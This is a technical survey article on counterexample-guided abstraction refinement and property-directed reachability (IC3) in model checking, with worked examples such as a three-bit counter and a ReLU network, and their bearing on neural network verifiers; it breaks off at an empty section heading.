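# Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement and property-directed reachability, and their influence on neural network verifiers

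## Safety, abstraction and the two verification problems

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) and property-directed reachability (PDR, or IC3) are algorithms for model checking, the automatic proof that a computing system meets a precise specification. Both are used to determine whether a system can ever reach a state that it must never be in. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues presented CEGAR in 2000, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, for hardware designs too large to search state by state. PDR followed about ten years later. In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley recalls that it grew out of asking whether algorithms might do better if they proved things the way people often do, one small lemma after another.

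CEGAR and PDR each start with an abstraction that allows more behavior than the real system, try to prove the abstraction safe, and refine it where the proof fails. Neural network verifiers are newer and have a similar task, which is to prove that a trained network gives no forbidden output for any input in a given range. Some of them use CEGAR almost unchanged. PDR's influence on them is harder to identify, partly because the two verification problems differ.

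### Systems that repeat a step

A transition system is a set of states, some of them initial, with a relation that specifies which states can follow which. In a digital circuit, the state is the content of the memory elements (latches), and the relation describes one tick of the clock. *Agentic-IC3* (2026), a paper on hardware verification, uses the standard notation, in which a formula Init(X) (often shortened to I) over the state variables X describes the initial states, and a formula T(X, X′) describes the relation, with primed variables for the next state. A state is reachable if a finite chain of transitions leads to it from an initial state. A safety property P requires every reachable state to satisfy P, and a state that violates P is a bad state. Any violation can therefore be demonstrated by a finite path from an initial state to a bad one.

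A three-bit counter x, with bits b2, b1 and b0, starts at 0 and adds 2 at every step, modulo 8. It must never equal 5. The counter goes through 0, 2, 4, 6 and back to 0, so the reachable set is the even numbers and the counter is safe. The odd numbers form a separate cycle (1, 3, 5, 7, then 1 again), which the counter never enters.

Listing the reachable states is enough to check a system with eight states. The Fujitsu design on which Clarke and colleagues tried their method has about 500 latches, which allow about 2^500 states, a number with 151 digits. Specialists call this growth in the number of states the state explosion problem. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, the 2003 journal version by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, reports that data structures representing whole sets of states at once had already handled more than 10^120 states on some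 examples. They still could not handle large industrial designs.

Induction offers a way round the list. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains the initial states, is closed under transitions and excludes the bad states. Somenzi and Bradley, in *IC3*, write the three conditions for a formula F as

- I ⇒ F (every initial state is in F),
- F ∧ T ⇒ F′ (a step from F ends in F),
- F ⇒ P (F contains no bad state).

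The first condition is called initiation and the second consecution. No step count is needed, because a run that starts in F stays in F however long it lasts. For the counter, F can be b0 = 0. The number 0 has b0 = 0, adding 2 does not change b0, and 5 has b0 = 1.

The property itself usually fails as a candidate for F. For example, x ≠ 5 holds in every reachable state of the counter, but consecution fails at x = 3, because 3 satisfies x ≠ 5 and its successor, 5, does not. The state 3 is a counterexample to induction, meaning a state inside the candidate invariant with a successor outside it. It is unreachable, but x ≠ 5 is too weak to rule it out. Most of the work in safety model checking is finding a stronger formula that rules out such states.

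How much stronger is partly a matter of choice. The reachable set is the strongest invariant, as Somenzi and Bradley point out, and the weakest contains every state from which the system cannot reach a violation. In the counter these two are the same, because every odd number eventually leads to 5. The even numbers are therefore its only inductive invariant, and b0 = 0 is the shortest way to write it. Usually there is more than one invariant to choose from. If the counter added 4 at each step, it would reach only 0 and 4, but b0 = 0 would still prove it safe, with less detail than the exact reachable set. The search for an invariant relies on a general fact given in *Unbounded Model Checking* (Gurfinkel, 2019): a system is safe if and only if such an inductive invariant exists. An invariant implies safety by the induction argument, and if a system is safe, its reachable set is such an invariant.

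A SAT solver can check a proposed invariant. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* describes the SAT problem as deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a propositional formula makes the formula true. A solver returns either such an assignment or "unsatisfiable", and modern solvers can support the second answer with a proof that a separate program checks. To prove an implication, one asks the solver for a case in which it fails. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", the implication holds. When asked for a state with x ≠ 5 whose successor is 5, the solver returns x = 3, but it finds no state with b0 = 0 whose successor has b0 = 1. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver does the same for formulas that also contain, for instance, arithmetic. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* gives the example "a is not at least 3, and a is at least 3 or at least 5". A solver that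 treats the two inequalities as unrelated true-or-false variables can satisfy this formula by making "a ≥ 5" true and "a ≥ 3" false. The arithmetic part of an SMT solver rejects that combination, so the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable.

PDR depends on the particular form of the formulas that solvers work with. A literal is a Boolean variable or its negation. A cube is a conjunction of literals and describes a set of states. For example, the cube b2 ∧ ¬b1 ∧ b0 describes only state 5, while b2 ∧ b0 describes both 5 and 7. The negation of a cube is a clause, a disjunction of literals that excludes exactly the states in the cube. The clause ¬b2 ∨ b1 ∨ ¬b0 excludes only state 5. The counter's invariant, ¬b0, is a clause with a single literal and excludes four states.

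### Why a proof carries over and a violation may not

An over-approximation, or abstraction, is a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more. Clarke and colleagues obtain one by merging states, using a function h that maps each real state to an abstract state. An abstract state is initial if h maps at least one initial real state to it. One abstract state has a transition to another if some real state mapped to the first has a transition to some real state mapped to the second.

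Applying h to each state in a run of the real system gives a run of the abstract model, by construction. If no abstract run reaches a bad state, and h never merges a good state with a bad one, then no real run reaches a bad state either. This proves the real system safe without exploring its full state space.

A violation found in the abstraction, however, may not exist in the real system, in which case it is called a spurious counterexample. Suppose an abstract state B stands for several real states. The abstraction may allow a step from A to B because of one of them and a step from B to C because of another, so there need not be a real run that contains both steps. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. If green and yellow are merged into one state, "go", the real step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself.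 The abstract light can then stay at "go" for ever, so the claim that red always returns fails in the abstraction although it holds for the real light. This claim is about what must eventually happen, so it is not a safety property, but spurious violations of safety properties arise in the same way.

An over-approximation can therefore report a violation that the system does not have, but it cannot miss a real one. Under-approximations remove behaviour, so any violation they contain is real, but finding none does not prove the system safe. Testing a system on a sample of runs has the same limitation.

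Refinement makes an abstraction more precise while keeping it an over-approximation. CEGAR refines a simplified model of the system, using each spurious counterexample to decide where to add detail. PDR keeps the real transition relation and refines a sequence of sets called frames, each of which over-approximates the states reachable within a given number of steps.

### ReLU networks and the query (N, P, Q)

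A feedforward neural network is a composition of layers, each of which maps one vector of numbers to another. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, which together map x to f(Ax + b). The individual entries of the vectors are the neurons. In a ReLU network, the activation function is either ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), applied to each entry separately, or the identity, which is used mostly in the last layer. Bollig builds a network with three hidden neurons and weights of 1, −1 and 0 that computes the larger of two numbers. A second network has the same layout but less regular weights, such as 0.33 and −0.1, and as with trained networks, it is not clear what function it computes.

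Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, express verification as a query (N, P, Q): is there an input x that satisfies P and whose output N(x) satisfies Q? This notation may confuse readers who come from model checking, because P is a condition on the input and Q describes the violation, not the requirement. The answer "unsatisfiable" therefore means that the network is safe, and "satisfiable" comes with an input that breaks the requirement. In a typical query, P describes a small box around one image, so every pixel can vary slightly, and Q describes the outputs that give a wrong label. Verifiers share a file format for such queries, VNN-LIB, which is based on the input language of SMT solvers.

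A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

The requirement is that the output is at most 1.6, so Q is f(x) > 1.6. For x ≤ 0, the second neuron outputs zero and f(x) = x + 1, which rises from 0 to 1. For x ≥ 0, both neurons pass their inputs through and f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1. The true maximum is therefore 1, and the requirement holds. A cruder calculation bounds each term separately. The first term is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so the output is at most 2, which is too high to prove the requirement. This bound is correct but loose, because the first term equals 2 only at x = 1, where the second equals 1. It is another over-approximation, this time of a range of numbers instead of a set of states.

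A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. A verifier that computes the bound of 2 and then returns "unknown" is sound but incomplete.

### The cost of an exact answer

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result Katz and colleagues published in 2017. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems, of which SAT was the first known, are the hardest in NP, and nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found that the 2017 theorem was right but that both halves of its proof had gaps. Their repairs show fairly precisely what makes the problem hard.

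The first half must show that the problem is in NP. The natural certificate is a violating input, but its entries are real numbers, and the original argument put no limit on how many digits they need. Sälzer and Lange use a different certificate: a list recording, for each ReLU neuron, whether its input is negative (the neuron outputs zero) or not (it passes the input on). Once the list is fixed, every neuron computes a linear function, so the query becomes a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. It also follows that if any violating input exists, one of modest length does.

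So the hard part is choosing the list. A ReLU neuron is unstable if its input can take either sign over the region. Only the second neuron in the running network is unstable, so two cases were enough to find the maximum. A network with n unstable neurons can have up to 2^n cases. Complete verifiers usually use branch and bound, which tries to rule out most of them in groups.

The second half of the proof translates an arbitrary SAT problem with three literals per clause into a network. Each Boolean variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Negation is 1 − x, and a clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3), which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The sum of the clauses is required to equal the number of clauses. The translation must also exclude inputs such as 0.4, and the original proof was weak on this point. One building block, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε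 − 1) for a small ε, equals ε on the interval from 0 to 1 only at the two end points, so a condition on the output can exclude all values in between.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is also NP-complete for networks with many layers, only four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. The proof encodes a whole truth assignment in the digits of that input. With one neuron per layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The cases of two and three neurons per layer are still open.

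NP-completeness describes the worst case. SAT is also NP-complete, and solvers routinely handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. Because of the theorem, however, tool builders must choose between two kinds of verifier, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes. A complete verifier runs a search that may take exponential time, while an incomplete one replaces the search with a polynomial-time approximation and sometimes gives no answer.

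### One repeated step and a fixed stack of layers

A transition system applies the same relation repeatedly, with no limit on the number of steps, whereas a feedforward network applies a fixed number of different layers, once each. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied how this difference affects the complexity of verification by taking a ReLU network with four neurons per layer and feeding its output back in as its next input. For a single application, deciding whether some input leads into a given region is NP-complete. If the network may run up to T times, the problem remains NP-complete when T is written in unary, as T strokes, but becomes NEXP-complete, which is provably harder, when T is written in binary, where twenty digits suffice for a million. With no bound, the problem is undecidable, because such a network can simulate any Turing machine by storing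 the machine's tape in the digits of its state, and a general method would therefore also decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

Undecidability requires both real-valued states and endless repetition. A finite system such as a circuit must revisit a state after at most as many steps as it has states, so its safety is always decidable in principle. This limit is eight steps for the counter and 2^500 for a circuit with 500 latches. An inductive invariant is useful here because checking one step covers runs of every length.

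A feedforward network has a fixed number of layers, so a verifier can carry bounds forward from the input through each layer and stop after the last. "Closed under transitions" also has no obvious meaning here, since the numbers leaving one layer go into a different layer with different weights and often a different number of neurons. Sälzer and Lange contrast reachability in state-based programs, which is a matter of path length, with reachability in networks, where the number of layers fixes the length and the difficulty comes from the breadth of the continuous space in between. The exception is a network that works as a controller and repeatedly chooses new actions. The network and the machine it steers then form a transition system, so a verifier must again consider what happens after arbitrarily many steps.

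## Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement

Merging states can make a system small enough to check. In 2000, engineers who knew the design usually chose which states to merge, although Kurshan's localization reduction had automated a coarse version of this choice in 1994. His method keeps the variables closest to the property, lets all the others take any value at any time, and restores some of them when a counterexample turns out to be spurious. Each variable is therefore either kept whole or left out. Clarke and colleagues wanted abstractions that keep only part of the information in a variable, and they found a way to use a spurious counterexample to determine which part is missing.

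Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement builds an abstraction from the text of the program and runs an ordinary model checker on it. If the checker finds no violation, the real system is safe and the procedure stops. Otherwise, a separate algorithm checks whether the real system can follow the abstract counterexample. If it can, the tool reports a bug; if not, the tool splits one abstract state and runs the model checker again.

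### Building the first abstraction

The tool starts from the elementary conditions, such as x < y, that occur in the property or in the program's branching statements. It groups states that agree on all of these conditions into blocks, and each block becomes one abstract state. Because the property's own conditions are included, a block never mixes states that satisfy the property with states that violate it. The branching conditions are included to preserve what Clarke and colleagues call a "control flow skeleton" of the program. In one of their examples, x and y each range over 0, 1 and 2, and the conditions are x = y, x < y and y = 2. The nine pairs of values fall into five blocks. The pairs (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1) share a block because all three have x greater than y and y not equal to 2.

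This way of merging states is called existential abstraction because one real step between two blocks is enough for an abstract one. Computing it exactly can be impractical for a large design. The tool may then abstract the transition relation of each group of variables separately and combine the results. This adds some steps that the exact abstraction lacks, but the result is still an over-approximation, and the replay handles any spurious paths from the extra steps like any others.

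### Replaying the path and finding where it breaks

Suppose the model checker returns an abstract path of n states that ends in a violation, and let B1, …, Bn be the blocks of real states along it. The replay computes a sequence of sets:

- S1 = B1 ∩ I, the initial states in the first block,
- Si = Img(Si−1) ∩ Bi for i from 2 to n, where Img(S) is the set of all successors of states in S.

Si contains exactly the real states that a run can occupy after following the path as far as block i. If Sn is not empty, a real run matches the whole path and the violation is genuine. If one of the sets is empty, the path is spurious, and the abstract state just before the break is the failure state. Its block contains up to three kinds of real states:

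- Dead-end states are the ones in the last non-empty Si. A real run can follow the path to them, but they have no step into the next block.
- Bad states have a step into the next block, but no real run that follows the path arrives at them.
- Irrelevant states are neither.

Here, unlike in the previous section, a "bad" state need not violate the property. States that do violate it are called error states below.

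Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with twelve states in four blocks, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11, 12}, and an abstract path through all four. The replay gives S1 = {1, 2, 3}, S2 = {4, 5, 6}, S3 = {9} and an empty S4, so the failure state is {7, 8, 9}. State 9 is a dead end, and state 7 is bad because the abstract step into the last block exists only because of it. Any split that separates 7 from 9 removes the spurious path. State 8 is irrelevant and can go on either side.

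### Which properties carry over, and why the loop ends

The method applies to more than safety properties. Clarke and colleagues use ACTL*, a logic for stating properties of all paths, such as that p always holds or that every path eventually reaches p. If such a property holds in the abstraction, it also holds in the real system. This is not guaranteed for a claim that some path leads to p, because that path may be spurious.

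A run that violates an "eventually" claim goes on forever, so the abstract counterexample ends in a loop. Replaying a loop is harder than replaying a finite path, because one abstract loop can correspond to several real loops of different lengths, and unrolling it until the pattern repeats may take exponentially many rounds. Clarke and colleagues prove that far fewer rounds are enough. If the smallest block in the loop has m states, a real run that passes through it m + 1 times must visit one of its states twice, and the part of the run between those two visits is a real loop.

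The refinement loop always reaches an answer on a finite system, provided that the property's counterexamples are paths or loops. Each refinement splits a block into non-empty parts, and there cannot be more blocks than states. In the worst case, every block ends up with a single state and the abstraction is the real system again. The counter, starting from two blocks, needs at most six refinements. For a large circuit, this limit is too high to guarantee much in practice, and the number of refinements actually needed depends on how the blocks are split.

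### The smallest split is hard to find

Splitting a block into few pieces keeps the next abstract model small. The tool stores the abstraction separately for each group of related variables, so a block is a kind of rectangle, and every cut has to go all the way across. Without this restriction, two pieces would always be enough, one for the dead-end states and one for the rest. Clarke and colleagues give an example with two variables, one with the values 3, 4 and 5 and the other with the values 7, 8 and 9. Dashes mark the irrelevant states.

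| | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | bad | – | – |
| **8** | dead-end | – | bad |
| **9** | – | dead-end | dead-end |

Keeping columns 3 and 4 together and cutting everywhere else leaves six blocks. Keeping columns 4 and 5 together and rows 7 and 9 together leaves only four, and still no block contains both a bad state and a dead-end state.

The irrelevant states act as wildcards. A row with many of them may be compatible with two other rows that are incompatible with each other, so the tool has to choose which one to group it with, and an early choice can rule out better ones later. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest refinement, the one with the fewest blocks, is NP-hard. They reduce from the NP-complete problem of dividing a graph's vertices into at most K groups so that every two vertices in a group share an edge. They also argue, through a link to graph colouring,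 that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest number of blocks well unless P = NP.

If there are no irrelevant states, there is only one coarsest refinement, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds it. The tool always uses this algorithm, treating any irrelevant states as bad. The result always removes the spurious path, but it may have more blocks than necessary.

### The counter under CEGAR

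The counter from the previous section adds 2 at each step and must never reach 5. Its only condition is x = 5, so the first abstraction has two blocks, {5} and everything else. The large block contains both the initial state 0 and the state 3, whose successor is 5, so the abstraction has a one-step path from that block to {5}.

The replay starts with S1 = {0}. The only successor of 0 is 2, which is not in {5}, so S2 is empty and the path is spurious. In the failure state, 0 is the dead end, 3 is the bad state, and 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 are irrelevant. Three ways of handling the irrelevant states lead to very different runs.

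| Split of the failure state | Sets split off, in order | Refinements | Final number of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant states stay with the bad state | {0}, {2}, {4}, {6} | 4 | 6 |
| Irrelevant states stay with the dead end | {3}, {1}, {7} | 3 | 5 |
| Even states go with 0, odd states with 3 | {0, 2, 4, 6} | 1 | 3 |

The top row shows the tool's default rule, with x treated as a single variable. It separates the reachable states one at a time, which amounts to listing them. The middle row splits off only the offending predecessor. Once 3 has its own block, an abstract path still reaches it, because 1 leads to 3 and shares a block with 0. Splitting off 1 exposes 7 in the same way. The chain stops after 7, whose only predecessor is 5 itself. The parity split in the bottom row finishes at once, because its initial block is the counter's inductive invariant, so no abstract path leaves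 it.

All three runs begin by splitting one block into two. Their first steps are equally coarse, but one completes the proof while the others barely advance it. The gap grows with the size of the system. For a 32-bit counter, the parity split would still take one refinement, whereas removing predecessors would take 2^31 − 1, about two billion. How long CEGAR takes thus depends largely on whether a refinement captures a reason that also rules out later counterexamples, and the coarsest refinement of the current block may not do that.

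### The first experiments

Clarke and colleagues built their method into the model checker NuSMV and ran it on a 200 MHz PC. They compared it with NuSMV plus cone of influence reduction, a standard technique that deletes variables that cannot affect the property. On a model of the PCI bus, the time fell from 2,343 to 546 seconds. On the largest of three industrial designs from Synopsys, the initial abstraction removed 173 of the 190 variables, and the time fell from 617 to 15 seconds. Smaller designs gained less; one went from 35 to 30 seconds. Cone of influence reduction deleted nothing from the Synopsys designs, so the comparison for those designs was in effect with the full model.

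Memory use also changed. The tool stores sets of states and transitions as binary decision diagrams, which are compressed graphs of Boolean functions. Building the abstract transition relation sometimes required more nodes than before, but the model checking that followed required far fewer. On the largest Synopsys design, the node count for model checking fell from about 2.4 million to 365,000.

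The hardest test was the Fujitsu design, a multimedia processor with about 61,500 lines of hardware description code. The aim was to check the transactions on its internal buses. Neither NuSMV with the cone of influence reduction nor another recent model checker could finish. The new tool abstracted 144 of about 350 variables, needed three refinements and found a bug that nobody had noticed. But people had already done much of the simplifying. Leaving out three functional units had reduced the design to about 4,000 registers, and Fujitsu's engineers had then removed the data path by hand, leaving about 500 latches for the tool. The result shows that CEGAR could go further than its competitors on a prepared model, but not that it could have replaced the preparation.

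### Predicates and interpolants

Later versions mostly describe blocks with predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about a state. With k predicates, an abstract state is a list of k bits, one for each. Refinement means adding predicates, and the hard part is finding them. In the counter, the predicate x = 5 gives the initial two blocks, and adding b0 = 0 gives the parity split.

Craig interpolation is a common way to refine the abstraction. If two formulas A and B cannot both be true, an interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and contains only variables that A and B share. Rümmer (2025) explains in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* how to apply this to a spurious path. One writes the path as a conjunction: the first state is initial, each state leads to the next, and the last state is an error state. The conjunction is unsatisfiable because no real run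 matches the path. Splitting it at the i-th state gives A, which describes the path up to that state, and B, which describes the rest. They share only the variables of state i, so the interpolant describes that state alone. It holds for every state that the first part of the path can produce, and no state that satisfies it can reach the error along the second part.

The new predicates come from a sequence of such interpolants, each implying the next across one transition. Every abstract initial state then satisfies the first predicate, every abstract state one step later satisfies the second, and so on up to a predicate that no error state satisfies. As Rümmer points out, this removes every abstract path of the same length to an error state, including those the model checker has not yet found. Longer or shorter paths may remain.

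For the counter, the formula is x₁ = 0, x₂ = x₁ + 2 and x₂ = 5. The strongest valid interpolant for the first state is x₁ = 0, the weakest is x₁ ≠ 3, and "the lowest bit of x₁ is 0" lies between them. These correspond to the three splits in the table of runs, so interpolation alone does not determine which one to use. Solvers extract interpolants from their proofs of unsatisfiability. These proofs tend to use only the facts they need, so the predicate often omits details specific to one path. A proof that uses only the lowest bit gives parity. But the middle bit also yields a contradiction, because it is 1 for the number 2 and 0 for the number 5. A predicate on the middle bit removes the two-state path, but the abstraction then has a three-state path to 5 that needs another refinement.

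The same thing happens with software. Rümmer discusses a loop that computes Fibonacci numbers in two variables, a and b, and must return a non-negative a. After two rounds of unrolling, one possible interpolant is b ≥ 1. This is true at that point of the run, but it is not an inductive invariant, since a large negative a would make the next b negative. The condition that a and b are both at least 0 is an inductive invariant. Interpolants are therefore candidate invariants, and their usefulness depends on the procedure that computes them. Rümmer lists methods for controlling their logical strength, size and vocabulary, and notes that interpolation is now a standard part of verification tools.

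### Refining only where it is needed

Each added predicate can double the number of abstract states, and the original loop rebuilds and rechecks the whole abstraction after each refinement. In *Lazy Abstraction*, Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2002) avoid both problems by building the abstraction during the search and using different predicates in different parts of it. Their tool, BLAST, checks C programs.

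Their main example is a function that must never take a lock it already holds or release one it does not hold. One branch contains a loop that takes the lock and copies the variable `new` into `old` on each iteration. It may then release the lock and add 1 to `new`. The loop repeats as long as `new` and `old` differ, and the program releases the lock after the loop ends.

BLAST begins by tracking only whether the program holds the lock. It soon finds an apparent error in which the program takes the lock, releases it, adds 1 to new, leaves the loop and releases the lock again. No real run does this, because leaving the loop requires new = old and the program has just made them different. BLAST works backwards from the error, computes which states at each point could follow the rest of the path, and compares them with the states that the forward search found there. Just before the program takes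 the lock, the condition for following the rest of the path includes new + 1 = new, which is impossible, so this point is the pivot state.

The pivot and the failure state can be far apart. A forward replay would get stuck only at the loop exit, but the missing information, that `old` was once a copy of `new`, arises earlier. BLAST takes the predicate `new = old` from the proof that the condition is unsatisfiable and repeats the search from the pivot with this predicate added. The function's other branch needs a different predicate, about the variable `got_lock`, and BLAST tracks it only there. The finished search of the first branch stays valid. To deal with loops, BLAST stops exploring a point when an earlier visit to the same program location already covers all of that point's possible states.

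The counting argument for termination fails here because a program with unbounded integers has infinitely many states. Henzinger and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide in general whether a finite set of predicates is enough to prove a given program correct, so any such method may run for ever on some programs. Their method is certain to stop if the predicates allow no infinite chain of weaker and weaker statements and the program's states fall into finitely many classes, where all states in a class have the same possible behaviour. According to Rümmer, newer implementations often build the abstraction lazily in this way, and the Impact algorithm stores no predicates and generates new ones for each path it examines.

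### Letting a language model propose the abstraction

CEGAR can correct an abstraction from any source, including a language model. In recent work on hardware, *NeuroAbs* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to choose which parts of a circuit description to simplify. If the property concerns only a processor's ADD instruction, for instance, the model may replace the results of subtraction and bitwise AND with a value that can be anything. An SMT solver then checks that each rewritten statement still allows everything the original allowed, and the tool discards rewrites that fail. About 95% of the rewrites passed, including some that changed nothing. Because of this check, a poor suggestion from the language model can waste time but cannot lead to a false proof.

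When the model checker finds a violation, the tool reduces the counterexample to the assignments relevant to the violation. If none of them involves a free value, the violation is real. Otherwise the tool restores the original statements behind the free values and tries again. It does not test whether the counterexample also exists in the original circuit, so it may restore a statement needlessly. Restoring whole statements is also closer to Kurshan's all-or-nothing treatment of variables than to the fine splits of the 2000 method. Refinement still took only 1.65 iterations and about seven seconds on average.

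Yan and colleagues tested this on three open-source processors and a communication peripheral, using two model checkers that already had their own abstraction methods. The average proof time fell from 607 to 335 seconds with AVR, which won the 2020 hardware model checking competition, and from 18.7 to 16.9 seconds with RIC3, which won in 2024. In eight longer runs that they describe in detail, generating and checking the rewrites took between 274 and 664 seconds. That is short compared with a search of more than six hours, but it would far exceed a saving of two seconds, so the approach makes sense mainly for problems that are slow to solve without it.

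## Property-directed reachability

Property-directed reachability (PDR) proves a system safe by collecting many small clauses. Each clause excludes some states, at first only for a limited number of steps. Every query to the SAT solver covers a single step of the real system rather than a path of several steps.

### From IC3 to PDR

In 2007, Aaron Bradley and Zohar Manna published a model checker that strengthened a property one clause at a time. For each state that was a counterexample to induction, it searched for a clause that excluded the state and was inductive, given the property and the clauses already found. This worked well when such a clause existed. Otherwise, the tool could only exclude that single state and go on to the next, and on some systems it ended up listing states.

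The difficulty is that facts may depend on each other. Suppose x and y both start at 1 and each step replaces both with x + y. Neither x ≥ 0 nor y ≥ 1 is inductive alone, because the other variable might be negative, but together they are inductive. Bradley, who gives this example, notes that if y ≥ 1 is the property to be proved, the tool may assume it, and x ≥ 0 then becomes inductive. Larger groups of interdependent clauses could still cause the method to fail.

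Bradley's solution was to require each clause to hold only for a limited number of initial steps. Such clauses are easier to find, and they can exclude any unreachable state for some number of steps. The algorithm can then extend clauses that depend on each other to later steps together, until they hold permanently.

Bradley described the new method in a technical report in March 2010 and entered his implementation, IC3, in that year's Hardware Model Checking Competition. The name stands for "Incremental Construction of Inductive Clauses for Indubitable Correctness". IC3 came third, narrowly behind two mature systems that each combined several methods, and solved 37 more problems than the 2008 winner. It did so with a SAT solver that was already considered outdated. *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (Bradley, 2011) explains that this mattered little on most problems because IC3's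 queries are numerous but trivial. For one design, IC3 made 753,335 queries in 178 seconds and produced a proof of 1,723 clauses.

In 2011, Een, Mishchenko and Brayton presented a simpler and faster version of Bradley's method in *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability*. Bradley's program was called IC3, but the method had no name, so they called it property-directed reachability. Both names are still in use. The description below follows their version.

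### What the frames must satisfy

PDR maintains a sequence of frames F0, F1, …, FN and adds a new one whenever it has dealt with the last. The frames always satisfy these conditions:

- F0 = I, so the first frame is exactly the set of initial states.
- Every later frame is a set of clauses. A frame with no clauses allows every state.
- Fi ⇒ Fi+1. From F1 onwards, every clause in a frame also appears in all the frames between it and F0.
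- Fi ∧ T ⇒ F′i+1, so a step from a state in Fi ends in Fi+1.
- Fi ⇒ P for every frame except the last.

A run starts in F0 and moves at most one frame further with each step, so Fk over-approximates the states reachable in at most k steps.

If two adjacent frames Fi and Fi+1 have the same clauses, the proof is complete. Any step from a state in Fi leads to a state in Fi+1, and therefore in Fi, so Fi is an inductive invariant.

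Bradley's original version required the last frame to satisfy P as well, so it needed a separate check for violations after zero or one steps. Een and colleagues dropped this requirement and measured no loss of speed.

### Blocking a bad state

Each round begins with a search for a bad state in the last frame. If the solver finds one, the algorithm creates a proof obligation (s, N), which consists of a cube s that can lead to a violation and the frame in which s must be shown unreachable. To handle an obligation (s, k), the solver checks whether the previous frame contains a state outside s with a successor inside s:

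Fk−1 ∧ ¬s ∧ T ∧ s′.

If the formula is satisfiable, the solver returns such a predecessor, m. The clauses in Fk−1 are then too weak to exclude s from Fk, so the algorithm creates the obligation (m, k−1) and handles it first. This may lead to a predecessor of m in an earlier frame, and so on. If the chain reaches an initial state, the property is false. Each link is a step of the real system, so the counterexample is never spurious.

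If the formula is unsatisfiable, s is unreachable within k steps. The algorithm drops as many literals from s as it can so that the cube covers more states. It then adds the negation of the resulting cube as a clause to F1, …, Fk and returns to the remaining obligations.

Once the last frame contains no bad state, the algorithm adds a new frame with no clauses and tries to push every clause forward. A clause in Fk moves into Fk+1 if no step from Fk violates it. The algorithm also deletes any clause that a shorter one in the same frame makes redundant. If two adjacent frames are now identical, it stops; otherwise it looks for a bad state in the new last frame.

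PDR always handles the obligation with the lowest frame number first. Bradley interprets this number as an estimate of how far the obligation's state is from an initial state, so the algorithm works on the state that seems closest to completing a counterexample. Without this rule, two states that are each other's predecessors could generate the same obligations repeatedly.

After blocking s in one frame, PDR also queues it for the next, because a state that leads to a violation must be unreachable in every frame. The search can therefore find counterexamples longer than the sequence of frames. In the 2010 competition, IC3 found a 124-step counterexample in an Intel design after building 49 frames.

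PDR always terminates on a finite system. Each new clause excludes at least one more state from some frame, so every round ends. The frames cannot grow forever because there are only finitely many states to add. For a system with n state variables, this gives an upper bound of 2^n frames with 2^n clauses each. Een and colleagues remark that such a large bound does not explain why the algorithm is fast in practice.

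### Why the query may assume ¬s

The query can assume ¬s while proving that the system stays outside s because the argument is an induction over a limited number of steps. The cube s contains no initial state, so every run starts outside it. Because the query is unsatisfiable, no step from a state in Fk−1 outside s can enter s. All earlier frames are subsets of Fk−1, so the same holds for each of the first k steps. The clause ¬s is then called inductive relative to Fk−1.

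Adding the assumption ¬s lets the solver reject more cubes as unreachable, so the algorithm can drop more literals, but it also makes it harder to know which ones to drop. Without ¬s, dropping a literal only makes the target larger and easier to reach. A literal that cannot be dropped at first still cannot be dropped after others have been removed, so a single pass through the cube finds a version from which no further literal can be dropped. With ¬s in the query, a larger target also leaves fewer states outside from which to enter it, so a drop that fails at first may succeed once other literals have been removed.

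The effect appears in the counter from the earlier sections, which starts at 0, adds 2 modulo 8 and must never reach 5. If the previous frame has no clauses, the starting state only has to lie outside the cube.

| Cube | States in it | A step into it from outside |
|---|---|---|
| b2 ∧ ¬b1 ∧ b0 | 5 | 3 → 5 |
| ¬b1 ∧ b0 | 1, 5 | 3 → 5 |
| b2 ∧ b0 | 5, 7 | 3 → 5 |
| b0 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | none |

Dropping either b2 or b1 alone leaves a cube that the counter can enter, but dropping both leaves one that it cannot. A procedure that tries dropping one literal at a time and gives up when the query is satisfiable would miss this smaller cube. Finding a cube with the fewest literals may require testing exponentially many combinations.

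Bradley uses the failed query to choose which literals to drop. The solver returns a state outside the cube that leads into it, and his procedure keeps only the literals that the cube and this state share. For the cube 101 (state 5), the solver returns 011 (state 3). They share only b0 = 1, so one failed query is enough to reach the cube of all odd numbers. The procedure repeats this until the cube can no longer be entered, or until it contains an initial state, in which case the attempt fails. To save time, IC3 stops after failing to remove three literals and keeps the clause it has, even if a shorter one exists.

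### Two runs of the counter

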